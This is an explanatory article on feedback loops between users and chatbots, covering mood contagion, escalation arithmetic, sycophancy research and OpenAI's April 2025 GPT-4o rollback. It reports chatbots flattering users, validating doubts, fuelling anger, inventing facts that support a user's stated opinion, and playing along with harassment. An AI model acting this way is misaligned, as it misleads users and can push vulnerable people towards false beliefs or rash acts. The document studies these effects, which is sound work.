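# Feedback loops between users and chatbots: tone, pacing, topic and framing

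## What a feedback loop in conversation is

A feedback loop is a process in which each party's output becomes the other's input, so a change can return to its source larger or smaller. In a conversation with a chatbot, the user's message shapes the chatbot's reply, and the reply shapes the subject, mood and conviction of the user's next message. Over many messages, this loop can produce changes that no single message would explain. For example, a distressed person may become calmer, or a passing suspicion may become a certainty.

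An invented example shows how this happens. On Sunday evening an office worker gets a message from her manager, who wants to meet at nine the next morning and gives no reason. She tells a chatbot that the manager never does this and asks whether she should worry. The chatbot replies that an unexplained meeting at short notice can be a sign of something serious, and suggests that she save copies of her performance reviews that night. "Oh God," she writes. "She was short with me on Thursday too. I think they're letting me go." The chatbot then calls the message and Thursday's curtness a worrying pattern and explains how to prepare for a dismissal, including what to ask about severance pay. The exchange has taken four turns, a turn being one message by one party, and no new information has come from the manager.

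In a second version of the evening, the user sends the same opening message but the chatbot's first reply is different. It says that a bare request like this is unpleasant to get on a Sunday night, that managers send them for all sorts of reasons, and that nothing in the wording points to a bad one. It asks whether anything is due this week. "The budget, I suppose," she writes. "She did say she wanted to go through it." The chatbot then suggests spending twenty minutes on the figures and leaving the rest for the morning. Thursday never comes up. All the later differences result from changing the chatbot's first reply.

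The first version is an example of escalation, a rise over several turns in emotional intensity, stakes, intimacy or conviction. De-escalation is a fall in any of these, or a halt to their rise. The calmer reply acknowledges the user's worry without taking it on, so it differs from mirroring, in which one party adopts the other's tone, style or content in its next message. People do this for each other too. *From partner synchrony to corner support*, a paper on competitive dancers and boxers, describes how a partner who stays calm instead of mirroring distress gives the other person information that limits escalation.

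### What changes on each side

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The reply therefore depends on the text the model starts from, which is called the context. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that at every chatbot turn, the software gives the model the entire conversation, along with standing instructions from the company or the user.

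Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, call an exchange of many turns a feedback process because the model's earlier responses become context for its later behaviour. In the first version of the Sunday evening, the context for the second reply included both a frightened message and the chatbot's advice to save copies of performance reviews. Guidance on severance pay is a natural continuation of that context, but it would be a strange one in the replay. Self-influence is the effect of a party's earlier messages on its own later ones, and it can preserve a mistake as easily as a sensible line of thought. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, use the term "context pollution" for errors and habits of style that spread from one reply to the next in this way.

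During a chat, the model normally does not learn as it did during training. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed, and the same model can serve another user at the same moment without any trace of the first user's alarm. Only the text in its context changes. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, compares this text to a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. The context has a size limit, so in a very long chat the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. A measured opening can then disappear while the heated recent messages remain. Some products also store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so the chatbot's side of the loop can outlast a single chat.

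The user changes by other means, starting with mood. A person who has just read that a meeting may be a bad sign is more likely to remember Thursday, and to remember it as cold. Beliefs also change, often with poor justification. The office worker may treat the reply as a second opinion and so count her own worry twice, since the chatbot's only source was her message. Expectations change more slowly, as the user learns what kind of answer tends to come back and begins to write with that answer in mind. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why people respond so differently to chatbots, describes users who learn which phrasings bring useful responses and who adapt to the chatbot's conversational style.

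The alarm thus stays with the user in a way it does not stay with the chatbot. If the office worker closes her laptop after the fourth turn, she is still alarmed when she goes to bed, while the chatbot's alarmed replies are stored text that does nothing until someone continues the conversation. She also has access to things the model lacks unless she types them in, such as her manager's expression, a colleague's opinion and the meeting itself.

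### Amplifying and damping feedback

A single line of arithmetic captures the difference between the two versions of the evening. Let x stand for the user's alarm, on a scale where 0 is her ordinary state and 100 is panic. One exchange, meaning a user message and the reply to it, turns the present value into the next one:

x(next) = g × x(now)

The number g is the gain of the loop. The feedback is amplifying if g is greater than 1, because each exchange increases the alarm, and damping if g is between 0 and 1, because each exchange reduces it. If g is exactly 1, the alarm stays the same. After n exchanges, the alarm equals its starting value multiplied by g to the power n, so small differences in gain compound. The table starts from mild unease, x = 10, and follows it through five exchanges. The last column shows a loop whose gain falls as the alarm rises.

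| Exchanges completed | g = 0.8 | g = 1.2 | g starts at 1.2 and falls as alarm rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 17.3 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 20.7 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 24.9 | 18.0 |

After five exchanges, a gain of 0.8 leaves about a third of the original unease, while a gain of 1.2 increases it to two and a half times its original size. No single step looks dramatic, so a reader who saw only the rise from 14.4 to 17.3 might not notice anything wrong.

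The gain depends on both the chatbot and the user. It is the amount of the user's alarm that the reply reflects, multiplied by the amount of the reply's alarm that the user takes on. Suppose the office worker absorbs 80 per cent of the alarm she reads. If the chatbot mirrors her exactly, the gain is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the alarm dies away. If it overstates her alarm by half, the gain is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the alarm grows. A more anxious user might read 20 per cent more alarm into a reply than it contains. Exact mirroring then gives a gain of 1.2, and the alarm dies away only if the replies carry less than about 83 per cent of the alarm in the user's messages. The same chatbot can therefore be harmless to one user and bad for another. Estimating the two factors from real transcripts takes statistical work, because each party also tends to keep its own tone regardless of what the other writes.

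A constant gain of 1.2 would push the alarm past 100, the top of the scale, at the thirteenth exchange. Real loops level off because the gain falls. There are only so many stronger words to use, and a person can only get so frightened. Users tire, get a message from a friend, or fall asleep. Many chatbots also have training or filters that steer replies towards caution once a message contains clear signs of danger. The systems analyst Donella Meadows argued that runaway loops are rare because a correcting loop usually starts to work sooner or later. Her example was an epidemic, which slows down when it runs out of people to infect, or sooner if people take steps to avoid infection.

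The last column of the table shows this with the rule g = 1.4 − 0.02x. The gain is 1.2 when alarm is 10 and falls to 1 when alarm reaches 20, so alarm rises towards 20 and levels off there. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different quantity, a model's drift away from its assigned goal, with a recurrence that also has restoring forces and a stable level. A conversation that has stopped getting worse may simply have reached its stable level, which may still be uncomfortable. In the table, that level is twice the user's initial alarm.

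A damping loop does not always bring a user back to calm. If she keeps rereading her manager's message, and each rereading adds 2 points of fresh worry per exchange, the rule becomes x(next) = 0.8 × x(now) + 2. Her worry then settles at 10, where the 20 per cent removed in each exchange equals the 2 points added. With a gain of 0.5 it would settle at 4. So even when the gain is below 1, it affects how far worry from a steady source can build up. Meadows thought it usually better to reduce the gain of a self-reinforcing loop than to strengthen the forces that oppose it, and compared this to driving more slowly instead of asking for better brakes.

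The arithmetic uses only the present level of alarm, but a chatbot writes from the whole context. A calm reply can lower x once. It can also stay in the context and make the next calm reply more likely, which lowers g. The replayed Sunday evening depends on this second effect.

Engineers call self-reinforcing feedback "positive" and self-correcting feedback "negative", but the words don't imply that the result is good or bad. Whether a loop helps or harms depends on what it strengthens or weakens and on whether the facts support the change. Amplification helps when it builds a student's confidence after they solve a first problem, or a lonely person's resolve to ring a friend. Damping does harm when it reduces a justified fear. If the office worker had mentioned receiving a formal warning the week before, the soothing reply would have been the worse of the two.

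### Channels and time scales

Alarm is one of several things that can pass back and forth between a user and a chatbot, and the two influence each other through five channels. Tone is the emotion in the messages, such as the fright in "Oh God" or the calm of the reply about the budget. Agreement is how far one party confirms what the other has said, and it becomes sycophancy when a model agrees with, flatters or validates a user more than the facts warrant. Pacing is the timing and length of the conversation, including latency (the time between sending a message and seeing the reply begin), silences, and closing questions that invite another message. Topic is what the two are talking about, which can move step by step from a meeting to a dismissal or, in a delusional spiral, towards a false belief that user and chatbot build up together. Framing is what they take the conversation to be, such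 as a task, a confidence, a story or a romance.

A change in one aspect of a conversation, such as its topic or framing, can lead to a change in another, such as tone. When the first chatbot suggested saving copies of the reviews, its wording was not especially emotional, but the suggestion confirmed a guess, introduced a new subject and turned a casual question into preparation for an emergency. The user's tone changed to match.

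These loops run on three time scales. The shortest is a single exchange, lasting seconds or minutes, in which the user or chatbot responds to the mood and content of the other's last message. The next is the whole conversation, over which the chatbot's context grows and the user's mood and beliefs build up. The longest lasts months and consists mostly of habit, plus whatever the product stores about the user.

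Research on couples uses a similar division. *From dyadic coping to emotional sharing and multimodal interpersonal synchrony*, the plan for a laboratory experiment, groups the ways partners regulate each other's emotions by how long they take: up to about ten seconds, up to roughly an hour, or weeks to years. The fastest kind mostly involves facial expressions, gaze, breathing and movement. A typed chat has none of these, so words and timing have to replace them, and a user cannot see a listener's reaction before finishing a sentence.

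Over months, the user and the chatbot shape each other's routines. The user opens with a familiar greeting, and the chatbot answers in a familiar register. According to *The User-In-Context Framework*, the range of their interactions narrows as the user selects from what the chatbot offers. The direction of a loop over months can differ from its direction within a single conversation. For example, if someone calms down every night with a chatbot's help and therefore stops calling a friend, the loop in each conversation is damping, but the person's reliance on the chatbot grows over time.

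## Emotional tone: how user and chatbot take on each other's mood

People in conversation tend to grow more alike in mood and manner of speaking. Psychologists call the spread of mood emotional contagion. One person unintentionally copies another's expressions and movements, and comes to share some of the feeling behind them. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) describes a verbal counterpart, emotional alignment, in which a speaker's replies match the other person's style of expression and its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is).

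In a typed chat, user and chatbot can convey emotion only through words. Researchers track this emotional tone with sentiment scores, which a program assigns to text according to how positive or negative the wording is. A miserable person can write politely, so a rise in sentiment scores is weaker evidence of a better mood than people's own reports of how happy they are.

### Chatting compared with journaling

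*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of evidence. In the winter of 2023–24, 334 people in the United States chatted with OpenAI's model GPT-4, and another 193 wrote journal entries. The journal writers spent about a minute on each of twelve questions, on subjects ranging from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. The chatters had three conversations of around five minutes, each on a topic chosen at random from the same set. After every entry or conversation, participants rated their happiness at that moment from 0 to 100. Hidden instructions described GPT-4 as an "empathic and therapeutic chatbot" and told it to help users explore their emotions.

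People who talked to the chatbot were happier than the journal writers on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was wider for more painful topics. Adjusted for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression, the estimated gap was almost zero for gratitude and about 18 points for hurt feelings. The two groups' opening words were similar in length and sentiment, so the difference seems to have arisen after the chatbot's first reply rather than from excitement at talking to an AI.

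The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. People who chatted spent about five times as long on each topic as people who wrote in a journal, and the extra time may itself have helped. Participants also did not rate their happiness just before each topic, so it is unclear whether the chat lifted them above their earlier mood or repaired a dip that the question had caused.

### Mirroring from a higher level

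Heffner and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-4 score the text from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Across whole conversations, the chatbot's sentiment score rose by 0.59 points for each one-point rise in the user's, from a base of 3.90 when the user's score was 0. A user whose messages score 2 would therefore get replies that score about 5.1, and a user at 8 would get replies at about 8.6. The chatbot partly mirrored the user's tone, but with a positive bias, and was the more positive of the two in 90 per cent of cases.

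On negative topics, the users' sentiment rose by about 0.94 points per exchange and the chatbot's by 0.82. On positive topics, the users' sentiment fell by 0.37 and the chatbot's stayed level. Heffner and colleagues conclude that people discussing painful subjects gradually took on the chatbot's positive tone. But the questions may explain part of the change in sentiment. Someone asked to describe feeling very low will probably begin with the low point, and someone writing about gratitude will begin with the best thing in their life. Later messages then have more room to move towards the middle, as the users' messages did on both kinds of topic.

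To explain the happiness ratings, the team borrowed an idea from laboratory decision tasks, in which momentary happiness follows the gap between what people get and what they expected. They applied it to words and called the gap a sentiment prediction error, or sPE:

sPE = sentiment of the user's message − expected sentiment

happiness ~ β₁ × sPE(first) + β₂ × sPE(middle) + β₃ × sPE(last)

The expected sentiment is 5, the midpoint of the scale, for the first message, and the sentiment of the user's first message for every later one. The middle term averages everything between the first and last messages. The fitted weights were 2.20, 0.55 and 0.97, and the middle one fell just short of statistical significance.

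Suppose a user writes four messages about hurt feelings that score 2, 4, 5 and 7. The first error is −3, the middle errors average +2.5 and the last is +5. If the weights apply to raw points, the three terms are about −6.6, +1.4 and +4.9, which nearly cancel out. A journal writer with the same opening would have only the first term, −6.6.

Heffner and colleagues fitted the model only to the chats, but its predictions for the journal writers correlated at 0.47 with their actual average happiness. The model is much less precise for single conversations, with a typical error of 23 points on the 100-point scale. It also uses proxies for users' expectations, because asking about them would have interrupted the chat. The same results fit a simpler interpretation, that people whose messages grew more cheerful ended up happier.

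### Influence from one message to the next

The user's and chatbot's tones can rise together because each responds to the other, or because both respond to the topic. Heffner and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a cross-lagged panel model, which uses two regressions to predict each party's current sentiment from the previous sentiment of both.

| Present sentiment of | Weight of user's previous sentiment | Weight of chatbot's previous sentiment |
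|---|---|---|
| User | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Chatbot | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Each party's tone depended more on the other's previous message than on its own, and this dependence was equally strong in both directions. The analysis cannot fully rule out a common cause. For example, in a conversation about guilt that is heading for a reassuring close, both sides grow more positive with every message, so the tone of the chatbot's last reply predicts the tone of the user's next message even if the user only skimmed that reply.

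On positive topics, the chatbot's previous message accounted for 46.1 per cent of the variation in users' sentiment that the model could explain. On negative topics it accounted for 68.6 per cent. The user's own earlier message accounted for the rest, and Heffner and colleagues report that this self-influence weakened as topics became more negative. A person who opened with an account of a depression soon wrote in a different tone, so the earlier message predicted the later one poorly. The two shares must add up to 100 per cent, so the chatbot's share rises when the user's falls, even if each reply moves the user no more than before. The researchers don't report that the chatbot's effect on the user changed with the topic, so its larger share doesn't necessarily mean that unhappy people are easier to influence.

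### Whether a shared mood grows or fades

The four coefficients can also give a rough idea of the loop's gain. Let u and c stand for how far the user's and the chatbot's sentiment are from their usual levels:

u(next) = 0.21 × u(now) + 0.35 × c(now)

c(next) = 0.35 × u(now) + 0.18 × c(now)

Suppose a bad stretch of conversation leaves the user and the chatbot each 2 points below their usual levels. The user is 1.12 points below after one exchange, 0.61 after two, and 0.33 after three. The ratio between successive values approaches about 0.545, the largest eigenvalue of the 2 by 2 matrix of coefficients. This is the factor by which the slowest-fading pattern shrinks, so a shared deviation loses nearly half its size per exchange. A mismatch, such as a gloomy user with an unusually cheerful chatbot, fades faster. The other eigenvalue is about −0.155, so each exchange shrinks the mismatch to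 less than a sixth of its size and reverses its sign.

This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the experiment. It assumes that the user and chatbot update simultaneously, once per exchange. If the user updates first and the chatbot responds to the new message, the largest eigenvalue drops to about 0.42. The eigenvalues are the same whether the coefficients are in raw points or standardised units, provided that the spread of each party's scores stays the same from one message to the next.

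If self-influence stayed the same, the pull in each direction would have to rise from 0.35 to about 0.80 before a shared mood began to grow. The average conversation is well below that threshold. But the coefficients come from pooled data on hundreds of people talking to a chatbot instructed to be therapeutic. Even with a average this low, a few users could have loops that amplify mood.

### Companion apps and shared stories

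The people in that experiment talked for only a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. On companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, users return to the same character for friendship or romance. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues gathered more than 30,000 screenshots of such chats that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and used a classifier to score the messages for eight emotions.

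When a user's message scored higher on an emotion, so did the reply. The link was strongest for joy, with a slope of 0.33, about three times the slope for anger (0.11). The slope was 0.17 for sadness and 0.07 for surprise, the lowest. Overall, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than users, and more joy, optimism and sadness. The added sadness could be sympathy or a character's own distress-like language.

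Chu and colleagues go further and write that the chatbots amplify emotional signals. They took the first user message in each chat that scored above 0.5 on an emotion and compared the reply with the chatbots' average for that emotion. The replies scored above average, but a reply can be angrier than a chatbot's average and still much calmer than the message it answers. Slopes this far below 1 suggest that this usually happened, although scoring errors would also flatten the slopes.

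The screenshots give less information about how chatbots affect users' moods. Users crossed the 0.5 mark first for seven of the eight emotions, which suggests that they usually set the tone. But the median chat had only five turns, and people choose what to post. Chu and colleagues warn that the collection over-represents extreme exchanges, and that longer chats might show more influence on users.

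*Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen, 2025) reports a field study of whether people and a chatbot take on each other's tone. Visitors to a Danish museum were invited to take turns writing a story with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over nine days they made 3,230 contributions to 27 stories, each new visitor continuing where the last had stopped. GPT-4o's passages followed the tone of the visitors' passages just before them, but the tone of the visitors' passages showed no reliable relation to what GPT-4o had just written. When the researchers replaced the visitors with a second language model, tone carried over in both directions, so the turn-taking format alone does not explain why the visitors didn't follow GPT-4o's tone.

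Fundal and colleagues also report a "rubber-band effect". If the difference between a visitor's tone and the model's grew from the early part of a session to the middle, it tended to shrink by the end, and vice versa. The slope relating the second change to the first was −0.68 for visitors and −0.45 for the paired models. Random fluctuation alone would produce a slope of about −0.5, because an unusually high middle value makes the first change look like a rise and the second like a fall. Only the visitors' slope is steeper than that, so the evidence for a real return to a baseline is weak.

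The same asymmetry appeared in a milder form in a later experiment. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) analysed 87 stories, each written by one person and one of four newer models over ten exchanges. A one-point rise in the valence of a person's passage was associated with a rise of 0.232 in the model's next passage. A one-point rise in the model's passage was associated with a rise of 0.091 in the person's next passage, which is small but statistically reliable. The models moved in the same emotional direction as their partners on 58.9 per cent of turns, while the people did so on 49.2 per cent, about the rate expected by chance.

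All four models followed people's tone about equally closely, but their own typical tones differed. Qwen 2.5 wrote the most positive passages, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's were darker on average than the human authors'. GPT-4's positive bias in the journaling experiment therefore doesn't generalize to every chatbot and task.

### Why the studies disagree about direction

Heffner and colleagues found equal influence in both directions, while both storytelling studies found that the model did most of the adapting. The results probably differ mainly because the tasks did. A visitor who writes that a dragon has burned down a village need not feel gloomy, and can use or ignore the model's tone to suit the plot. A person who describes their own guilt to a chatbot instructed to be empathic is much more likely to care how it responds.

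Research on opinions offers some support for this explanation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people discussed controversial topics with chatbots. The participants' opinions barely shifted, while the chatbots' stated positions moved much more. Either side's position was most likely to change when participants told personal stories.

The studies also drew on different populations. Heffner and colleagues recruited paid volunteers to match the US population. The museum visitors often worked in groups and discussed what to type. Most people in the 87-story experiment came from a Danish university, and the Reddit users belonged to communities whose members tend to be young and male.

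The studies also measure influence differently. The cross-lagged model adjusts for each party's own previous message, while the storytelling studies mainly relate one passage to the next without that adjustment. The storytelling studies also score fiction, where a sad sentence may reflect good writing rather than the writer's mood. The figures 0.35 and 0.091 are therefore not on the same scale, and they don't show that a chatbot influences a confiding user four times as much as a co-author. It is safer to compare the two directions of influence within each study.

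### What providers' data add

Evidence from everyday use comes mainly from the companies that run the chatbots. For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic researchers used an automated tool to search about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from April 2025. They found 131,484 (2.9 per cent) in which people talked to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need, such as for advice, coaching, counselling or companionship.

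The researchers then compared the sentiment of the first three and last three user messages in non-roleplay conversations with at least six user messages. On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a single cluster of changes centred near zero, which suggests that the average does not hide one large group that improved and another that spiralled downwards. The most common result was no change, and dramatic swings in either direction were uncommon. A small group could still have had serious declines.

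Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring but cautions that people may present a problem in their first messages and then discuss it in more neutral language, which would raise the score without any help from the chatbot. The journaling experiment had the same difficulty, but it had journal writers as a comparison group, and this study has no such group.

The scoring method is also a problem because the researchers instructed the classifier to judge only how people expressed their feelings and to ignore the subject. The instructions class "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. A user who moved from anguish to a calm and dangerous resolve, or who became elated about a false belief, would therefore count as having improved. Training a model to raise this score would reward both changes. Anthropic did not examine the reinforcement of delusions in this analysis,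 so the slight average rise is not evidence for or against delusional spirals.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot programme in which outside researchers designed their own studies of Claude conversations. In one, a University of Oxford laboratory studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Early results show that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed.

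These are associations, so they don't show whether Claude's warmth cheered people up or cheerful people prompted warmer replies. Claude also labelled both sides of each conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even if it has little evidence for it.

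### When matching comforts and when it intensifies

GPT-4's replies in the journaling experiment acknowledged a feeling without matching its strength, like the calmer reply to the office worker. Its replies to sad messages were sadder than its replies to happy ones, but more positive than the messages themselves. A reply at 5 to a message at 2 is close enough to seem like a response to what the person wrote, while leaving room for the user's tone to become more positive. Heffner and colleagues compare this to therapeutic strategies that first address a negative emotion and then offer a more positive interpretation. They also warn that a chatbot may distract people from working through the problem by steering them towards positive content.

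An experiment with a robot suggests that matching a speaker's emotion may make the listener seem more understanding without changing the speaker's own tone. Buracchio and colleagues had 42 university students talk with NAO, a small humanoid robot, about sleep, coffee and studying. For some students, NAO chose scripted lines to suit the emotion they had just expressed, and for the others it used neutral wording. Students with the matching robot rated it as more empathic and attributed more of a mental life to it. But they did not express more emotion, reveal more about themselves or find its advice more persuasive than the other students did. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because it had few participants and the topics were mild.

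Whether people want a chatbot as a listener may also matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) states the main result of a set of experiments in its title. The chatbot in those experiments wrote about 57 words per turn, and human listeners wrote about 15. A chatbot's tone therefore takes up much more of the conversation than a human listener's would, which could add to the comfort of someone who welcomes it and to the irritation of someone who does not.

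Matching a user's mood is more likely to intensify it when the reply does nothing to counter it. On companion apps, for example, Chu and colleagues describe an angry user who swears at a chatbot, which responds with a scream of rage. Using an automated classifier, they estimated that chatbots played along with about 45 per cent of harassing messages and rarely refused or deflected them. The estimate is rough because the classifier agreed with human judges only 61 per cent of the time. Still, users who want to fight with a chatbot can evidently do so, and each hostile reply gives them a reason to continue.

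High spirits are a less obvious risk. A chatbot's positive bias lifts a low mood but does not restrain one that is already too high. The companion apps followed joy and love more closely than any other emotion. That is harmless when someone is celebrating an exam result, but if they have stopped sleeping and are excited about a plan to spend their savings, an equally warm reply pushes in the same direction as their mood. In the journaling experiment, users' sentiment fell slightly on happy topics even though the chatbot stayed cheerful, so enthusiasm does not usually build on itself in a five-minute chat. However, those topics were gratitude and television shows, so the experiment did not test risky plans.

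A user's mood can also change the content of a reply. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested how models judged whether a user was in the wrong, with or without an earlier message about how the user had been feeling. When that message expressed distress, the rate at which Claude switched from blaming the user to clearing them rose by 16 percentage points, while GPT-4o's verdicts changed much less. The chatbot's own tone can affect content too. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that five models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs after being retrained to sound warmer. A distressed user may therefore receive a kinder judgement as well as a kinder tone, and can't easily tell whether the judgement is based on the facts or on their distress.

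## Agreement: how validation changes what a user believes

Agreement can change what a user believes even when the user isn't upset. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from chatbots and people. In one case, which The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it had been okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home because there are no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

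Suppose this conversation had continued. The user was unsure enough to ask, and now has what feels like a second opinion in their favour, although, as with the office worker, the chatbot's only source was the user's own message. The user's next message therefore leaves out the doubt and blames the council for not providing bins. A chatbot that tends to agree will agree with this stronger claim too, perhaps by offering to draft a complaint. After two exchanges, the user has gone from wondering whether they did something wrong to feeling wronged, without learning anything new about the park.

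The loop occurs only if the chatbot's replies follow the user's opinion more closely than they follow the facts, and the user treats those replies as evidence. If either condition fails, repeated agreement may be pleasant, but it won't strengthen the user's belief.

### Why training rewards agreement

The first condition comes largely from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model first learns from examples of ideal responses and then goes through reinforcement learning. There, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. If people give higher scores to replies that agree with them, training on those scores makes the model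 more likely to agree with users, even if nobody intended this.

People often prefer replies that affirm their views. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to explain that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

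OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of this preference affecting a product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

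The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a small trial had liked it. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause the problem. In its first statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release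 and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

Users reward agreement, training makes the model more agreeable, and users then reward the new model. This second feedback loop is slower than the one inside a conversation.

### How a rational user can become convinced of a falsehood

Users can meet the second condition, treating agreement as evidence, without making an error of reasoning. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loop can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from her assumptions. The paper models a Bayesian user, meaning one who revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model, vaccines are safe.

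Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 per cent chance that she expresses that view.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts, such as the day's news stories about vaccines.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
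4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

The chatbot only tries to support the user's latest statement and has no plan to convince her of anything. The parameter π is the share of its replies that are sycophantic.

In the basic version, the user assumes that every reply is impartial. Her updating rule is easiest to write in terms of odds, the probability that the false belief is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

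new odds = old odds × P(reply if vaccines are dangerous) ÷ P(reply if vaccines are safe)

In Chandra and colleagues' model, each fact is weak evidence. A worrying fact has a 60% chance of turning up if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe. The user starts at even odds that vaccines are dangerous. Each worrying reply multiplies those odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each reassuring reply divides them by 1.5.

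| Worrying replies minus reassuring replies | Odds | Confidence that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99% |

With an impartial chatbot, only 40 per cent of replies are worrying, because vaccines are safe. Her confidence in the false belief tends to fall, and the chance that it ever reaches 99 per cent is below 1 in 100. A sycophantic chatbot changes this because its replies depend on what she has just said.

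This happens even if the chatbot can report only true facts. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her if at least one of its two facts is worrying, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent. When she says they are safe, it gives a worrying reply only if both facts are worrying, which has a probability of 0.4² = 16 per cent. If every reply is sycophantic, then once she is more than about 71 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, the next reply she gets is more likely to strengthen that false belief than to weaken it. An unlucky run of three worrying replies is enough to take her past that level.

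Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood. This rate rose measurably even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, the rate reached one half. The other half of the users became just as confident of the truth, but only because they had happened to lean that way early on.

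Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but not to the level of an impartial chatbot. The team also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled users less often than the sycophantic one because its errors did not build on each other.

### What happens when the user knows

Chandra and colleagues then considered a better-informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic reply works but not how often the chatbot gives one, so she estimates that rate, π, as she goes along. She becomes convinced of the falsehood far less often. If the chatbot is sycophantic most of the time, she notices the pattern and stops relying on its replies. The danger is greater at moderate levels of sycophancy, because she still partly trusts a chatbot that is sometimes informative. Selected true facts mislead her more than invented ones, probably because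 the selection is harder to detect.

The large effect therefore depends on the assumption that the user takes each reply as an impartial report about the world. If she knew that the chatbot always invented support for whatever she said, a worrying reply would be equally likely whether vaccines were safe or dangerous. It would then multiply her odds by 1 and leave her belief unchanged.

A standard result in probability also limits how likely the informed user is to be misled. If she starts from even odds, her chance of ever reaching 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title therefore covers both a large risk for a user who is wrong about the chatbot and a small risk for one who understands it. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small risk still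 matters when a billion people use a product.

The model also leaves out every other source of information. A real user can ask a doctor or a friend, whose answers would weaken the loop. But real people are not ideal reasoners. Chandra and colleagues cite two men who became absorbed in false beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot and carried on even after they suspected it was flattering them.

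### More confident, but no closer to the answer

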